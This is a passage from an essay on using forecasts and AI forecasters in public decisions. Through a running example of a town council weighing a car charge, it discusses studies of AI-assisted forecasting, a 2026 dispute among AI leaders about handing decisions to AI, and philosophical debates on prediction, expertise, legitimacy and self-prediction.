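An experiment at the University of Pennsylvania tested one possible way to improve feelings between opponents. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, analysed the responses of 518 members of the public who had predicted figures such as carbon dioxide levels, the American poverty rate and the number of armed conflicts. Participants then saw forecasts and reasoning attributed to five fictional teammates, which Chen had adapted from the answers of real experts. Some participants, chosen at random, saw answers that resembled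 one another, while the rest saw a wide range.

Seeing a wider range of views made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw similar answers revised their own forecasts more often and felt warmer toward conservatives than people who saw diverse answers did. Feelings toward liberals and moderates differed in the same direction, but not to a statistically significant degree. Everybody in the experiment made forecasts, so it can't show whether forecasting itself reduces hostility. It does suggest that one session of reading other people's reasoning is not enough. A council that wanted the benefits found in the two-year tournament would probably have to make forecasting a habit and show members their scores.

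This brings back Harford's objection that somebody who orders a forecast from a machine misses out on the thinking that goes into making one. His point holds even if the machine is honest and more accurate than any person. He values scenario planning, in which people work through several possible futures, because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about things they would otherwise ignore. He also thinks forecasting in good faith makes people better, since they have to keep an open mind, see the world as others see it and admit mistakes. He would think hard before handing forecasting over entirely to machines.

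People who forecast with an AI assistant might combine its strengths with their own. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a language model as they worked. One assistant offered high-quality advice modelled on superforecasters. Another was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

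People with either of the stronger assistants made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group's. When the researchers left out one unusual question that had a large effect on these figures, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. They found no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's predictions too similar, which would have made the group's average forecast less accurate.

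People did better even with a deliberately flawed adviser. They may have questioned its advice and thought harder, or simply moved their forecasts toward those of a model that was still better informed than they were. Harford would welcome the first explanation but worry about the second. The researchers measured the accuracy of the forecasts, so their results can't distinguish between the two. A better test of his objection would be to take the assistant away after a few months and see whether people had become better forecasters, or more willing to change their minds, than a group that had worked alone.

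Until somebody runs that test, a council could protect some of the thinking by having each member write down a forecast and a reason before seeing the AI's number. The meeting would then begin with the largest gaps. If most members put the chance of a traffic fall at 30% and the AI forecaster puts it at 70%, they may find that they forgot the new bus lane, or that the AI had no information about the missing early bus. This takes an evening, so it makes sense for the car charge but not for next Tuesday's pollution level. Harford's objection matters most for decisions where people are still working out what they want.

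### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Leaders of the big AI companies argued in November 2026 about how far the use of AI should go beyond advice. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that this will happen and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show that they are safer.

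Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

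Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He wrote that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, but Axios stood by its report.

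In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but said his view was "mixed" on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought society might need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI, and to slow some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks. Altman had also called a gradual handover a terrible idea, so the two men's public positions were closer than the quarrel suggested.

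Amodei's distinction fits the case for advice fairly well. Estimating how much traffic will fall is a task that a council can give to an AI forecaster, much as it now gives it to a consultant, but choosing between the shopkeepers and the people who breathe the air is part of governing. The comparison with self-driving cars is also less persuasive for that choice than for the estimate. Nearly everybody wants fewer crashes, and anybody can count them, so a good safety record is a strong reason to let the car drive. A good forecasting record is a reason to believe the traffic forecast, but it does little to help the council decide how much the shops matter.

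The distinction is harder to apply to the life-critical cases that Amodei mentioned in February. Suppose an AI system forecasts a flood and orders an evacuation. It has completed a task, but it has also used public authority to make people leave their homes. Kayyem would require a responsible official to approve the order first. If the water is an hour away, that official can read the forecast but will have little time to question it.

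## The case that prediction displaces choice

Amodei's distinction holds only if a council can hand over the forecasting and keep the governing. Critics doubt that this is so easy. Some of them fear the power of whoever owns the forecasting system. Others object that forecasts turn political questions into technical ones, or that people who keep asking what will happen stop imagining alternatives. Critics often raise these worries together, but one can be right and another wrong. For example, a town that owned an honest AI forecaster outright would have no outside owner to fear, but its councillors could still stop arguing about what they wanted.

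### Forecasts as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Prophecy* in April 2026. On the Lawfare podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she argued that a prediction sounds like a description of fact, but facts belong to the past, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. She thinks it is too often "a kind of power play in disguise" by someone who would gain if listeners acted on it. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people use some sentences to do things, as when an official marries a couple. Telling a friend that it will rain tomorrow is a way of telling them to take an umbrella. By the same reasoning, a consultant who tells the council that traffic will double without a £5 charge is recommending the charge, and councillors should ask who pays the consultant.

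The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) disputes the idea that no statement about the future is factual, since two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Véliz's political argument doesn't depend on that idea. People don't take a forecast of a 70% chance as fact, but it can still give the forecaster influence over those who can't check it.

A forecast is hardest to check when acting on it prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that she will flee, she can't prove that she would have come back for her trial. Véliz thinks such predictions leave people with nothing to argue against. The council has a milder version of the problem, because once it adopts the charge, nobody will see how much traffic there would have been without it.

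Véliz's concern is with predictions about people, not with all prediction. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped's *The Perils of AI Predictions* quotes, she writes that if nobody were trying to predict people's lives, there would be less interest in surveilling them, and so in controlling them. She looks at her weather app every day, and she admires the use of AI to pick out promising molecules for new antibiotics, which scientists then test in the lab. When her interviewer suggested that people could both prepare and predict, she agreed.

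In the town, for example, the council's supplier might install cameras that record number plates and journeys, to predict how many drivers a charge would deter. If the records showed that some early-shift workers drive in at 5 a.m. whatever it costs them, the supplier could recommend charging £8 before 6 a.m., because it takes a share of the revenue. The workers would then pay more because the supplier could predict what they would do, even though nobody had lied about the traffic.

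Véliz goes further in Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, where she treats the ability to predict what people will do as a sign of manipulation and tyranny. This is too strong. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project got better at forecasting world politics through training and teamwork, without any control over the events. People can also be predictable because they keep their promises, like a nurse who turns up for her night shift. Véliz adds that democracy exists only when nobody knows who will win an election. But an election can be free even if a popular mayor is almost certain to win, because voters could still throw the mayor out.

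Her argument holds without these claims if the forecaster has a stake in the decision and the people who rely on the forecast can't easily test it or go elsewhere. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, gives a reason to expect this in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). He describes AI as systems that maximise a measurable objective, and argues that whoever controls the inputs (data, computing power, expertise and energy) chooses the objective. He calls these inputs the "means of prediction", after Marx's means of production. Prediction errors fall as developers add data and computing power, but by less each time. Companies have therefore spent huge sums on scale, and Kasy thinks universities and other non-commercial groups can no longer compete.

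In his view, most disputes about AI are conflicts between people. When an employer uses AI to screen out applicants who might join a union, the system may work exactly as intended, but the applicants object to the employer's aim.

Individual privacy rights would do little for the early-shift workers. Machine learning finds patterns across many people, and Kasy notes that developers can learn those patterns without revealing whether any particular person was in the data. A worker who refuses to share her journeys can still be predicted from those of colleagues who accepted a free parking app. Kasy therefore wants the people whom AI affects to control its objectives together, for example through randomly selected panels that meet regularly and make decisions. In a review of Kasy's book, the economist David Autor (2026) adds that citizens can do this without a computer science degree, just as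 they can vote on who has right of way at a crossing without being car engineers. They do need to know what the system maximises, what data it uses and which choices it covers.

Kasy's theory fits an AI forecaster less well than it fits a social media feed. A company can train a forecaster to get a good Brier score, which measures accuracy, an aim that shopkeepers and residents share. But the owner still decides which questions the system will answer, who sees the answers and what happens to the data. Ownership matters most when a forecast could bind the owner. Under Abaluck's scheme, the companies with the best forecasting models might be the ones that had to pause, so he has good reason to include precautions against collusion.

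Defenders of forecasting can reply that private and amateur forecasts already have this kind of power. The car-park owner has an estimate of what the charge would do to business, the traffic engineers have a spreadsheet and the council leader has a hunch. If the town refuses to commission a public forecast, these will still influence the decision, but fewer people will see them and opponents will find them harder to challenge.

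One of Véliz's own examples supports this reply. When the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. Students protested and the government backed down. Véliz thinks this was unusual, because most people treated unjustly by an algorithm don't know about the algorithm or are too isolated to protest. Publication therefore helps most when the people affected can find one another. Residents could also commission their own forecasts for $8 each.

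Véliz argues that bureaucrats, who were neither elected nor ruling by divine right, pushed the development of statistics because they needed a way to justify their decisions. She also worries that a modern official can say that the algorithm decided. Supporters of using forecasts as advice instead expect published forecasts to make officials more accountable. The result probably depends on whether the council has to give its own reasons, which should not include the fact that the model recommended the decision.

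### Habermas's three models

Officials who use a number to avoid responsibility for a decision are also treating a political question as a technical one. In 1961, according to SWP's *Modelle wissenschaftlicher Politikberatung*, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky described a system in which politicians merely carry out what experts have worked out. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas responded with "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", an essay that compares three ways experts and politicians can work together.

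*Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* (Hennen, 2012) describes three models of the relationship between expertise and politics. In the decisionist model, experts tell politicians what means are available, and politicians choose the ends according to power and interests. In the technocratic model, every political question is ultimately factual, so expertise replaces debate. Habermas rejected both and proposed a pragmatist model, in which people reconsider their aims given what is feasible and what it would require, and judge technical options by what they value. This model depends on an informed public debate.

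The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that both rejected models give discussion no chance to change people's aims. Decisionists treat people's values as fixed. Technocrats treat goals such as growth and security as objective necessities, so nobody gets to ask what sort of growth they want.

Futarchy is decisionist about ends and technocratic about means. Voters choose the goals and speculators find the means, but the market has the last word on each policy, whereas decisionist politicians can turn down the means that experts offer them. Futarchy would become technocratic about ends too if officials came to assume that any sensible town must want a higher index. Hanson leaves some room for the pragmatist model, because people can amend the index by pointing to choices it gets wrong. This would be slower than a public hearing, where a shopkeeper can listen to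 the night nurse and change sides the same evening.

A forecast trigger divides the work in a similar way if councillors debate and set the threshold themselves. If engineers set it and call it technical, the whole arrangement is technocratic. It therefore matters a great deal who does the separate analysis that Abaluck wants for his threshold, because an agency's risk experts could present their own view of how much danger is acceptable as though it were a finding.

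Even advice can be decisionist, because the councillor who compared 0.60 × T with 0.15 × S had already decided how much she cared about traffic and shops. Her use of the forecast would be pragmatist if the risk to the shops made her reconsider what she wanted from the town centre, and the council then asked for a new forecast with an exemption for shift workers.

*Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) offers some evidence on how well these models perform, from a survey of Swiss cantons' policies for preventing alcohol abuse. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs, while cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. The best combination overall was a dominant administration with close ties to scientists. This supports expert government, but only on measures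 of policy design and output. Habermas's objection is that citizens lose the chance to argue about what policy is for, which could happen even under a very effective administration.

The pragmatist model has been hard to put into practice. Habermas himself said that the conditions for it were missing. Hennen reports that panels of ordinary citizens can deal rationally with expert knowledge but usually have little visible influence on political decisions. In a comparison of 16 such exercises in Europe, they got more attention when interest groups had not yet taken firm positions, and when the organiser had a recognised advisory role, as the Danish Board of Technology did. A council that wants residents to shape the car charge should therefore hear from them before shopkeepers and clean-air campaigners have settled their positions.

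Where engineers already decide when pollution is bad enough to act, a rule that triggers action at a forecast pollution level may even start a debate. Their view of acceptable risk used to be in a spreadsheet, but once the council publishes it as a threshold, parents of asthmatic children can demand a lower one.

### Being right and being in charge

Suppose following the forecasts would usually lead to better decisions than the council would make itself. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he suspects the economist Bryan Caplan of believing that economists should get more votes because they know best, and he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

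One could try to fill the gap with the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Estlund replies that whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would then depend only on whether Catholic doctrine was correct. He thinks atheists would have a good objection even if it was. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many that are merely mistaken. He doubts that any group's claim to know better than the rest would meet this standard.

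Fairness isn't enough for Estlund either, because a coin toss is fair. He thinks a democratic procedure must also tend to reach good decisions, at least more often than chance would. He compares it to a jury trial, where a jailer has a duty to respect even a wrong verdict, partly because trials are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent. He thinks democracy is the most reliable procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view, though he allows that a less acceptable one might be more accurate.

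An AI forecaster with a long public record has a better claim to be trusted than the Catholics or the economists, because anyone can check its scores. Shopkeepers and residents might all come to accept its traffic forecasts. To extend Estlund's comparison, the forecaster could serve as an expert witness, but the town would still need a jury to decide whether it is fair to charge the nurse.

Estlund's argument also applies to a view Mills reported in her article on Anthropic, that refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational once AI demonstrably does better than people. Better results would be a reason to give the AI authority, but would not mean it already had any.

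Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) but said that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

The philosopher Jason Brennan has a cleverer response. He argues that incompetent people are not entitled to rule over others, rather than that competent people are entitled to rule. He calls this the "anti-authority tenet" in a passage that Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan imagines three juries, one that ignores the evidence, one that relies on conspiracy theories and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. None of them would have any authority over the defendant, and it would be no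 comfort to him that most other juries were careful. Brennan thinks voters hold the same kind of power over their fellow citizens, so citizens have a right to competent voters.

His remedy is to restrict the vote to people who can show they are competent, a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He concedes that this seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but defends it as less unjust than letting every adult vote.

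Brennan's principle gives some support to the use of forecasts. If councillors adopt the charge without finding out what it would do, a shopkeeper who loses her business can complain that they treated her negligently. But she could make the same complaint if a decision market with three ill-informed traders had imposed the charge. Brennan also requires decisions to be morally reasonable, and a market price of 62 cents is not a moral reason. His principle therefore supports well-informed councillors more clearly than replacing them with a market.

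The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would defeat democracy as well as epistocracy. If he is right, the test gives no reason to prefer votes to forecasts. Supporters of futarchy can also draw a simpler answer from Estlund's own discussion of doctors. A doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from the patients' consent. If the town votes to adopt futarchy and can vote to repeal it, the market's authority comes from those votes and need not depend on its accuracy. Residents who voted against it have not consented, but they didn't consent to the council's ordinary decisions either. Estlund's argument is stronger where nobody granted the authority, as when councillors feel unable to reject a forecast that is officially only advice.

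### One future or many

A town could keep its forecasters honest, control their authority by vote and still come to think of the future too narrowly. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political thinker, raised this concern in *The Art of Conjecture* (first published in French in 1964). Like Véliz, he thought that there are facts only about the past. He saw the future as uncertain, but also as where people are free to act. He called the futures that could plausibly grow out of the present "futuribles", and he wanted a public forum where people could propose and criticise conjectures about them. He supported forecasting as long as people considered several futures while they could still influence them.

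*The Future of the World* (2018), the historian Jenny Andersson's account of Cold War futurology, describes a long struggle over prediction and collective choice. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers each time, so their estimates tend to converge. Other futurists, such as the journalist Robert Jungk, wanted ordinary people to imagine their own futures instead of leaving this to governments and companies. Yet experts at RAND also wrote scenarios, including many about nuclear war, and a wide range of possible futures gives the public little say if the same few people write them all.

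Mona Sloane raises the same worry about AI in *Predicted*, a book from the University of California Press. Sloane (2026), in *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, describes a "prediction paradigm", in which schools, health services and employers that adopt AI put calculating probabilities ahead of other forms of judgement. She thinks this paradigm assumes that the future is knowable, linear and singular, and therefore not up for debate. For her, the biggest risk of AI is that people will silently agree.

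Sloane's point is unfair as a description of good forecasts, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance that traffic will fall also gives a 30% chance that it won't. The point is stronger when applied to the choice of questions, which can narrow the debate no matter how carefully the forecaster expresses uncertainty.

*Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI* (2026) argues, more radically, that forecasting has limits no better method can remove, because people who look ahead overlook the present conditions that make a great change possible. It proposes assuming instead that some future has already arrived and looking back from it. The town's residents might imagine that by 2040 nobody lives in the centre, then ask which of today's ordinary decisions led there. They could notice something no forecaster had been asked about, such as the steady conversion of flats into offices. But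 the exercise doesn't show how likely that future is, so it is more useful for finding questions to give forecasters than for replacing them.

Véliz also worries about how predictions affect what people attempt. She points out that campaigners for universal suffrage were told they could not succeed, and that many economists thought abolishing slavery was impossible. These examples show that predictions can be badly wrong, and that gloomy ones don't always stop people, since the campaigners carried on.

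Véliz's example of legal insurance is more worrying because it involves a rule. In Britain, she says, an insurer may pay for a case only if it puts the chance of winning at 51% or more. This forecast trigger is in private hands, and it ignores how much is at stake. A claim for £100,000 with a 40% chance of success is worth £40,000 on average, which could easily justify £15,000 in legal costs, but the insurer would refuse it. Somebody who expects to face such claims can keep insurers from funding them by making them slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. She adds that some fights are worth having at odds of 1%, because they are right. A town that dropped every proposal with poor odds would likewise give up some that were worth pursuing.

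Conditional forecasts are the best answer to the objection that prediction leaves people with a single future. The council could get forecasts for 20 versions of the charge for $160, at $8 each, including one with an exemption for shift workers and one that pays for an early bus. A resident who wants to ban cars from the centre altogether could ask what would have to change for the shops to survive the ban. Such a set of forecasts is much closer to de Jouvenel's futuribles than to a prophecy, and few councils could afford to have consultants study so many options.

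If the council also asked an AI system to suggest the options, it would depend on AI for both the options and the forecasts. Holding the public hearing before ordering the forecasts would be safer. When Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether AI assistants made people think too much alike, they looked at the probabilities people gave, not at proposals. To test Sloane's fear, researchers could show forecasts to some councils before they drew up their options and to others only afterwards. If the councils that saw the forecasts first produced fewer ideas, or more similar ones, the result would support her.

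## Whether a group can predict a decision it is still making

A forecaster can predict both the effects of the charge and the council's vote on it. Suppose a local news site asks an AI forecaster on the morning of the meeting whether the £5 charge will pass, and publishes the answer, an 80% chance. A shopkeeper can use that number to decide whether to look into deliveries by bicycle. It is less clear how a councillor who hasn't made up her mind should use it, since the outcome depends partly on her own vote.

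Philosophers have long argued about a simpler question, whether one person can hold a probability for her own act while she is still deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought she should not, and Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Critics of forecasting fear the reverse, that forecasts will crowd out collective choice. If Levi is right and his claim extends to groups, a council that is really deliberating has no use for a forecast of its own decision.

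### Betting on one's own vote

Prediction markets measure a person's belief by the price she will pay for a bet. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, pointed out that this method fails when the bet is about something she controls.

Suppose the councillor leans against the charge and would need to gain more than £4 to change her vote. A bookmaker offers her a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she votes yes. She takes it, votes yes and makes £5. If the bet instead cost £4 and paid £6, she would make only £2 by voting yes, so she would decline it and vote no. The odds are the same, because each price is two-thirds of the payout. If the bets had been about rain, she would have taken both or refused both, depending on whether she thought rain more than two-thirds likely. A bet on her own vote is in effect a bribe, so her choices show how much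 money it takes to change her vote, but not how likely she thinks she is to vote yes.

Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose the councillor prefers to vote yes, and the bet pays £1 if she does. She now has four options, because she can vote either way with or without the bet. At any price up to £1, she does at least as well by buying the bet and voting yes as by voting yes without it, so she should be willing to pay the full £1. If that price measures her belief, she is certain that she will vote yes.

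Levi adds that people can choose only among acts they think they might perform. A councillor who is certain she will vote yes has only one option left, so the advice to choose the best option can't rule anything out. Levi therefore concludes that she should assign no probability to either vote while she is choosing.

Despite his slogan, he concludes only that such probabilities do nothing to help a person choose, not that she contradicts herself by assigning them. Spohn makes the same point. To compare her options, the councillor needs to know how likely each outcome is after each vote and how much she would like it. The expected value of voting yes is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome | she votes yes) × the value of that outcome. This calculation doesn't use the probability that she votes yes.

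Levi also accepts that people can predict other people's choices and their own future choices. The councillor can forecast her vote on next year's budget, as long as she isn't already deciding it.

### What the critics reject

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, rejects the inference that if the councillor is willing to buy the bet and vote yes as a package, she is also willing to buy the bet by itself. If she had any doubt that she would vote yes, she would be foolish to pay £1 for a chance of getting £1 back. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes.

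Levi replies that a councillor choosing among the four packages controls both the bet and the vote, so she has no reason for doubt, and that if she is unsure how she will vote, she is guessing about herself rather than deciding. This is a reasonable answer for a show of hands right after the bet. It is less convincing for a decision that takes months to carry out, because she may intend to do it and still doubt that she will.

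In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the idea that bets measure belief in such cases. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would make him less likely to sleep, but he had a belief about it before anyone offered him the bet. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (2014), Rabinowicz and Eriksson treat this as a general problem for equating beliefs with betting rates.

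Hájek also denies that a rational person must be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if the councillor were certain of that, she might need an hour to work out which vote was the rational one, and both votes would remain possible in the meantime. He thinks it is natural for the probabilities she gives each vote to change as she deliberates. If a person is choosing between two job offers and one employer adds $10,000 to the salary, she can reasonably think she is more likely to take that job, even though she hasn't decided.

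James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, goes further in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He agrees that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief, and he thinks people need beliefs about their own acts to deliberate at all. On his account, as the councillor finds more reasons to support the charge, she becomes more confident that she will decide to vote for it. Her belief about what she will decide helps make itself true, so it isn't wishful thinking.

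Yet Joyce agrees with Levi on the point that matters most for the published forecast. He calls it "always fallacious" to reason that one is likely to do something and therefore should. The councillor may believe that she will probably vote yes, but that belief isn't a reason to do so.

### A modest version

Yang Liu and Huw Price defend a version of Levi's claim that survives most of these objections. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they imagine a guest whose landlady asks at breakfast whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. The second question is odd because he can answer it only by answering the first. They borrow an explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who asks himself whether he believes it is raining usually thinks about the weather, not about himself. Similarly, someone who asks what he is about to do usually thinks about what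 is worth doing.

On this view, people cannot predict their own choice from evidence, such as their past breakfasts, while they are still making it. The guest can still know what he will do, but he learns it by making up his mind. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not, but neither thinks that a person making a choice must follow the evidence about what she usually does.

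Liu and Price also consider a phone assistant that predicts its owner's choices while the owner is making them. The prediction might be very accurate, but the assistant is not part of the person who decides, because it doesn't share responsibility for the result. The same is true of an AI forecaster that puts a councillor's chance of voting yes at 75%. It may draw on a fuller record of her votes than she can remember, but she still has to answer to residents for her next vote.

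She could also spite the forecaster by deciding to do the opposite of whatever it publishes about her. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the broader claim that even full information about a free person is not always enough to predict what she will do.

Under the modest version, people should still take their own records into account. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Another runner always keeps to her training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place through a lottery. A bookmaker could offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to think of her training as a lottery, because she decides whether to give up. She should still use the 30% to plan, perhaps by finding people to train with.

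*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes the opposite error, in which a friend says that he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees that there are better uses for the money, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do. He may be right about how likely he is to gamble it away, but he is avoiding a decision.

A council can do this too. Suppose it has promised to spend the revenue from the charge on an early bus, but has kept only three of its last ten such promises. A member who shrugs and says the money will probably go elsewhere is like the friend with the windfall. The member would do better to write the bus into the same motion as the charge, so that a later council would have to vote openly to cancel it.

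### One councillor among nine

A councillor chooses only her own vote, not the council's decision. Suppose the council has nine members, so the charge needs five votes to pass. The undecided councillor thinks there is a 50% chance that at least five of the other eight will support it, a 40% chance that exactly four will, and a 10% chance that fewer than four will. Everyone votes at once, and her vote reveals nothing about theirs. The charge then has a 90% chance of passing if she votes yes and a 50% chance if she votes no.

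She can work all this out without predicting her own vote. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about game theory, where a player needs beliefs about how the others will reason and what they expect from her, but doesn't need to assume that her own choice will be rational.

The published 80% is different because it depends partly on how likely she is to vote yes. Spohn noticed that anyone who assigns a probability to an event that depends on her own act has also assigned one to the act. If x is the chance that she votes yes, then 0.9x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.8, which gives x = 0.75. If she accepts both the site's forecast and her own estimates of her colleagues, she must also accept a 75% chance that she will vote yes. Hájek would let her believe this, and Levi would tell her to set it aside until she has voted. On either view, the figures that help her decide are the 90% if she votes yes and the 50%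 if she doesn't.

She would be wrong to treat the vote as settled, because in this example there is a 40% chance that her vote decides the result. The same 80% forecast could also describe a council in which her vote makes no difference. If there were an 80% chance that at least five others would support the charge and a 20% chance that fewer than four would, the charge would have an 80% chance of passing whatever she did. The published number doesn't distinguish these two councils, so she should ask for a forecast of the other eight votes.

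That forecast would be evidence about her colleagues. If there is a good chance of a four-four split, she is in a strong position to ask for an exemption for shift workers. If the charge will almost certainly pass without her vote, she might spend the evening improving its details, or vote no to put an objection on record.

She might also learn something about the charge itself from her colleagues' leanings, if they have studied it more carefully than she has. But relying on their leanings is risky when they all use the same source. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, which models how groups form opinions before a vote, lists overcounting widely shared evidence as one way majorities go wrong. If six colleagues support the charge because they read the same consultant's report, their support reflects one report, not six independent judgments. If they support it because they saw that it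 had an 80% chance of passing, she has learned nothing about its merits. The paper finds that discussion before a vote usually reduces this kind of error but sometimes makes it worse.

Hájek thinks Levi's claim is especially implausible for a group like the council. Part of its appeal is the feeling that one can't look at oneself from the inside and the outside at once, and a group has no such feelings. He is right that forecasting and deliberation can go on together in a council. A clerk can keep an up-to-date forecast of the vote while the members argue, and each member can predict how the other eight will vote.

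A group can still commit the fallacy Joyce describes, because it doesn't depend on feelings. Joyce lets a person ignore evidence about what she will do only if the act is entirely up to her. The council's decision isn't entirely up to any one councillor, so each has to take account of evidence about the others, but it is up to the nine of them together. If the chair says the charge will probably pass, so there is no need to debate it, the council is treating its own choice as though somebody else were making it. In the worst case, all nine vote yes because they think the charge will pass anyway, which makes the forecast look accurate even though none of them has judged the charge to be a good idea.

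A council can reduce this danger by asking for forecasts of the charge's effects and leaving forecasts of the vote to people who have to plan around it. Council members who could trade in a decision market would face the same problem, since they would be betting on their own decision.

### The dispute over emission scenarios

Climate researchers argued over this kind of problem in 2001. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and deliberately given none of them a probability. The IPCC then used these scenarios and a range of climate models to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

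Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?*, a commentary in Nature, that policymakers can't judge how serious a threat is without some idea of its probability. If experts don't supply one, he argued, other people will make up their own. For example, a reader could assume that every value in the IPCC's range was equally likely, though nothing in the IPCC's work justified this, and put the chance of warming above 3.5°C at (5.8 − 3.5) / (5.8 − 1.4), or about 52%.

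Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal with *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that natural scientists base probabilities on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which don't exist for alternative paths of society, technology and policy. They feared that experts' guesses would hide the uncertainty.

Their reply was mostly about evidence, and Schneider had a fair answer, since forecasters regularly give useful probabilities for one-time events. Better evidence is less likely to resolve Levi's problem, because the governments that read these probabilities also help determine emissions. If experts put the chance of low emissions at 10%, a government might conclude that cuts are hopeless. But the experts may have chosen that number because they expected governments to do little.

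The right kind of forecast depends on who uses it. A coastal town planning a flood wall controls almost none of the world's emissions, so it can treat them much as it treats the weather. It needs Schneider's probabilities to decide how high to build. A large country can predict what other countries will do, but it should consider its own policy separately, as the undecided councillor does with her vote. Governments negotiating a joint agreement mainly need to know what would happen under each path they could take.

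The IPCC has mostly kept to forecasts of this last kind. Its 2021 report gives a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century under an intermediate scenario, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. These figures are conditional on the scenario, and the report doesn't assess how likely that scenario is. It does mention that recent changes in the energy sector have made the highest-emission scenarios seem unlikely.

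Other researchers did what Schneider wanted. Later in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published an analysis in Science that treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and found a 90% chance that warming would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C. More recently, a team led by the research organisation Resources for the Future asked experts to estimate probabilities for future emissions, taking into account the policies they expected governments to adopt. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used the resulting projections to estimate the damage done by each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. It is sensible for a regulator considering a single rule to use them this way, because most of the world's emissions depend on other people's decisions, but they would be a poor guide for a summit where all the large emitters were deciding together.

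## How accurate prediction markets and AI forecasters are

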